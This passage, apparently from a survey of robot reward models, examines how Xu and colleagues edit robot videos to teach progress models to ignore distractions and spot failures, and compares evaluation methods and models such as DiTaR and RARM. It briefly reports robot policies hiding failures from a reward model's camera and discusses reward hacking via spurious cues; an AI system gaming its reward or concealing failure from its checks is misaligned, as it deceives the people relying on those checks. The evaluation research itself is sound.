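| Edits that keep the outcome | Edits that break the outcome |
|---|---|
| A hand, board or cloth blocks part of the view | The gripper approaches or holds the wrong object |
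| Part of the background changes | The gripper is empty when it should hold the object |
| Irrelevant objects appear or disappear | The gripper keeps holding an object it should have released |
| Objects other than the target change colour | A different object takes the target's place |

Frame $i$ of a successful video with $T$ frames, numbered from 0, gets the progress label $g_i = i/(T-1)$. An edited copy of the frame gets $+g_i$ if the edit leaves the outcome intact and $-g_i$ if the edit breaks it. For example, a frame 60% of the way through the video is labelled −0.6 if it is edited to show the wrong object. Xu and colleagues describe the negative values as coordinates for training, not measurements of how badly an attempt has failed.

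The model compares two moments and predicts the change between them. If their labels are $\phi_b$ and $\phi_a$, the training target is

$$y = 100 \times \begin{cases} \dfrac{\phi_a-\phi_b}{1-\phi_b} & \text{if progress rises} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\phi_a-\phi_b}{\phi_b-L} & \text{if progress falls} \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is −1 if either frame shows a broken outcome and 0 otherwise. If the labels are equal, the target is 0. Going from an intact frame at 0.4 to its wrong-object copy at −0.4 gives a target of −57. Recovering from there to an intact frame at 0.5 gives +64. An intact frame paired with a copy that has a different background gives 0, which directly trains the model to ignore the background.

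Editing a video is harder than editing an X-ray because the change has to persist from frame to frame and across cameras. Xu and colleagues use only one type of edit per video. Changes to the background, irrelevant objects and colours begin with the first frame. The other edits begin when they make sense and normally continue to the end of the video. For example, a failure to release an object starts only once the robot should be letting go.

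To edit a frame, the generator receives it with up to 13 others from the same video and camera, in order, and may alter only that frame. Each camera's frame is edited in a separate request with the same frame number, task and type of edit. The prompt forbids moving the robot arm.

These rules encourage consistency but can't guarantee it. The reference frames are all unedited, so the generator isn't given the wrong object it drew in the previous frame or for another camera. The object's shape could change from frame to frame, and a reward model might learn to treat flicker around the gripper as a sign of failure. Xu and colleagues don't report having people or a separate classifier check how many edits succeeded. Such a check matters because readers found the requested lung nodules in only 70% of RoentMod's edited X-rays.

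When one generator makes both kinds of edit, traces of editing appear in both successes and failures, so a reward model can't infer the label from those traces alone.

The training data still lack the fourth combination in the invented table, since they contain no edited failures with a blocked view. Every source video is a success and gets only one edit, so added obstructions appear only in videos labelled positive, which is how a spurious cue arises. A policy can also produce this cue, as when robots hid their failures from SOLE-R1's camera.

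Another gap is that the outcome-breaking edits apply only to grasping and placing. Videos of opening, closing, switching and pushing get only edits that keep the outcome, so the model never trains on an edited video of a robot opening the wrong drawer, the failure that Robometer rewarded.

### What order consistency measures

Xu and colleagues evaluate the model mainly by order consistency. They add up its predicted changes along a video and calculate the rank correlation between the resulting progress values and the correct order. For $n$ frames without ties, this is

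$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a frame's predicted and correct rank. If five frames get the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, two neighbours are in the wrong order and $\rho$ is 0.9. A perfect order gives 1 and a reversed one −1.

On videos with outcome-preserving edits, order consistency rose from 0.906 to 0.958 when the model also received unedited frames from the original successful video, taken from before and between the two moments it was comparing. Both figures come from the same trained model, so training on edits did not cause the rise. The unedited frames show the scene without the obstruction, but they also show how far the original attempt had progressed, which could reveal the order of the two moments. A working robot has no unedited copy of its current attempt, so in use the model receives the robot's own earlier images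 instead.

Without the extra frames, the older model GRM-8B-Pro did better on these videos, at 0.939. The two models differ in more than their training on edits, so this doesn't show that training on edits made the newer model worse. In one example with a blocked view, the older model's estimate stayed near zero until late in the video, while a model trained on edits recovered much of the correct rise without extra frames.

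Order is a weak measure of success, since a control that outputs only elapsed time gets a perfect score on successful videos. *OpenGVL* (2025) calls a high score necessary but not sufficient. The measure is hard to interpret on videos with a broken outcome, because Xu and colleagues don't say whether the correct order there follows the falling labels or the frame numbers. If it follows the frame numbers, a high score means that estimated progress keeps rising during a failure.

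*RoboValue* (2026) tests whether a reward model is only tracking elapsed time. It plays a successful video forwards and then backwards while playback time continues, and averages the correlation between the model's scores and the correct direction of progress in each half. A model that responds to the scene can score 1, while one that tracks only elapsed time scores 1 in the first half and −1 in the second, for an average of 0. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reverses whole videos. Neither test shows whether a model can recognise when a robot is handling the wrong object, such as the wrong cup, because a reversed success still involves the right one.

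Xu and colleagues also measured success detection more directly. On 60 episodes, their model classified task completion with 96.1% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for GPT-5.5.

### Policies trained with the edited data

The researchers then trained policies with four versions of the reward model, which differed in whether they used edited training data and whether they used earlier images from the attempt. The simulated results are averages over three tasks. In the real-robot test, an arm had to fit a block onto four pegs, four times in a row.

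| Reward | Simulated success | Real insertions out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No edits, no earlier images | 72.2% | 46 |
| Earlier images only | 75.1% | 67 |
| Edits only | 80.6% | 50 |
| Edits and earlier images | 86.8% | 71 |
| True success signal alone, longer training | 85.8% | 48 |

In simulation, the edits raised success by 8.4 points without earlier images and by 11.7 points with them. On the real robot, the edits added four insertions with or without earlier images, which could easily be chance, while earlier images added 21. The real-robot task was designed to make earlier images useful, because the scene looks much the same at each of the task's four insertions. Xu and colleagues trained each version once, so how much the results vary between training runs is unknown.

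The experiment added both kinds of edit together. The simulated gain could come from ignoring distractions, from recognising failures, or from both.

It is also a mild test of reward hacking, because the policies received the true success signal and the model's progress estimate was used only for potential-based shaping, which in theory never changes which policy is best. A shortcut in the estimate could slow learning or misdirect it for a while, but it should not make failure more rewarding than success over a whole attempt.

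### Separating task motion from other changes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, try to remove distractions inside the model instead of editing its training data. Their method, DiTaR, learns from five-frame clips in two stages. Let $V_0$ be a compressed version of the clip's beginning, $V_1$ of what follows, and $\ell$ the written instruction. In the first stage, a network $D$ reconstructs what follows from the beginning, the instruction and a short code $z_{\text{irr}}$ computed from the clip:

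$$\hat V_1 = V_0 + D(V_0,\, z_{\text{irr}},\, \ell)$$

The instruction already tells the network about the task, so the limited space in $z_{\text{irr}}$ should go to changes that the instruction doesn't predict, such as camera movement. The second stage freezes this code and the network, and replaces the instruction with a new code:

$$\hat V_1 = V_0 + D(V_0,\, z_{\text{irr}},\, z_{\text{rel}})$$

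To reduce the remaining error, $z_{\text{rel}}$ has to supply what the instruction supplied before. Another network then learns to predict $z_{\text{rel}}$ from the preceding frames and the instruction. If its error at time $t$ is $e_t$, the reward is

$$r_t = e^{-e_t} - e^{-e_{t-4}}$$

A fall in the error from 0.5 to 0.2 gives a reward of about 0.21.

The separation is limited by how closely the instruction is linked to the task. If the arm always returns to rest after "open the drawer", the instruction predicts that movement too, and $z_{\text{rel}}$ may retain it. A constant wall colour is less of a problem because $V_0$ already contains it.

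### Moving the camera and changing the light

Li and colleagues altered the camera position and lighting in successful videos and measured how much each model's reward changed. They compared DiTaR with VIPER and Diffusion Reward, which score how well a video fits a generator trained on expert videos, and with the progress model ReWiND. The table gives the size of the change in percent.

| Videos and alteration | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | ReWiND |
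|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, camera moved | 24.3 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 59.5 |
| Simulated, camera turned 8° | 28.3 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 55.0 |
| Simulated, strong lighting change | 19.4 | 39.3 | 49.7 | 30.1 |
| Real, camera moved | 4.2 | 32.3 | 10.2 | 60.8 |
| Real, camera turned 8° | 4.3 | 34.7 | 16.1 | 30.0 |
| Real, strong lighting change | 1.6 | 21.0 | 29.5 | 10.2 |

In another simulator, switching to a second camera changed DiTaR's reward by 3.2% and ReWiND's by 18.5%. In a single video of a robot pressing a button, zooming in by a factor of 1.25 changed the reward by 1.4% for DiTaR, 33.5% for Diffusion Reward, 42.2% for ReWiND and 314.1% for VIPER.

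Percentage changes are also a poor way to compare models with different reward scales. If a model's average reward is 0.1, a shift of 0.3 is a 300% change. Adding 10 to all its rewards would reduce the same shift to about 3%. An average can hide changes in opposite directions within a video.

For the other half of the test, Li and colleagues disturbed the order of the frames. This lowered DiTaR's reward by 19.1 to 28.9% on the simulated videos, about as much as moving the camera or changing the light did. On the real videos, the reward fell by 3.2 to 7.0%, somewhat more than it did after the visual changes. DiTaR was the steadiest of the four models, but disturbing the motion didn't affect its reward much more than irrelevant changes did. All the videos came from experts, and shuffling the frames of a success doesn't turn it into a failure, so the test doesn't show what DiTaR does when a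 robot drops the cup.

DiTaR's steadiness may come partly from its training data. It learned mostly from three large collections of real robot video, while Li and colleagues trained the rival models on expert videos of the tasks in question. Replacing the two-stage code with a simpler one lowered the success rate of trained policies from 94.3% to 67.2%, which is good evidence that the code helps. Li and colleagues did not report camera and lighting tests for the simpler version.

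All the policies received the true success signal. On 12 simulated tasks, policies that also received DiTaR's reward scored 94.3%, compared with 65.2% for those given ReWiND's and 56.8% for those given the success signal alone. On four tasks in a second simulator, policies trained with any of the three rival rewards did worse than those trained without a learned reward. These results don't establish that DiTaR's steadiness under camera changes caused the improvement, because Li and colleagues don't report any such changes during policy training.

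The grid-world audit showed that a change in score need not affect the policy. But even a small change can matter when good and bad attempts score almost the same. In the drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues, a cue that raised Robometer's mean score for wrong-object failures by 5% would have put them above successes. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress faithfully, and that an accurate progress model can still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

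### A single altered success

In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested only the first half. Their reward model compares short clips of the robot's attempt with one successful demonstration and finds the best match. It gives a reward only when the match is close enough and is further along the demonstration than any previous match.

One study tested RARM on a single successful video of a real robot folding a shirt, altered in four ways by adding glare, a green tint, a black box or a change of perspective. In each case, the estimated progress stayed close to a straight line from start to finish. The study plots the curves but gives no error figures, and it doesn't test an altered video of a failed attempt or compare RARM with another model. An estimate based only on elapsed time would have matched the line exactly. RARM doesn't receive the time, so the result is more informative than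 it would be for a model that does, but RARM's progress estimate is designed never to fall, which makes a rising curve easier to obtain.

A separate comparison used unedited videos of one successful and one failed attempt at folding. The failure earned half as much reward as the success under RARM and 82 to 97% as much under four other models. Without RARM's requirement for a close match, the failure earned nearly twice as much as the success. This comparison is better evidence that RARM responds to the outcome, although two attempts also differ in many other ways.

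Yang and colleagues had also trained RARM on clips with random colour changes and cropping, so the green tint was a familiar kind of alteration. Xu and colleagues likewise tested Robo-Dopamine 2.0 on the kinds of edit used in its training. They did keep all edited copies of a video together, in either the training or the test data, which prevents the model from memorising scenes. Leaving one kind of edit out of training and making the test images with a different generator would show whether the model had learned to ignore irrelevant changes in general.

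### Audits of other people's reward models

No published study appears to have edited a named cue in real robot video to audit a reward model that other researchers had trained. Li and colleagues came close, but they retrained the rival models themselves. Luo and colleagues audited existing models by re-rendering scenes, which requires a simulator.

*PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added random noise to images from robots and people and tested how accurately existing models judged whether the second of two moments showed progress or regression. At the higher noise level, average accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.75 for the original Robo-Dopamine and from 0.71 to 0.66 for VLAC, another progress model. Several of the researchers had also worked on Robo-Dopamine, so the audit was not fully independent. Noise makes the whole image harder to make out, so the test concerns perception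 errors more than reliance on a particular cue.

An older alternative is to film new attempts under changed conditions. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) tested its classifiers on real attempts at inserting and removing gears, with a different camera angle or extra objects in view. Filming avoids the generator's mistakes, but two filmed attempts always differ in other ways besides the cue.

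Outside robotics, *IsoVRBench* (2026) changes one thing at a time to test 11 models that score computer-generated video. The two models that were best at recognising the output of a weaker generator did no better than chance when the frames were shuffled. The model that handled shuffling best ranked eighth at recognising the weaker generator's output.

The image-editing tools for a robot audit already exist. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits real images from overhead and wrist cameras, for example by adding a person behind the work surface, to find conditions in which a policy might fail. A reward model could score the same edited images to cover the first half of the test. The second half would need edits like Xu and colleagues' empty grasps and wrong objects, and a person would need to check that each edit changed the outcome.
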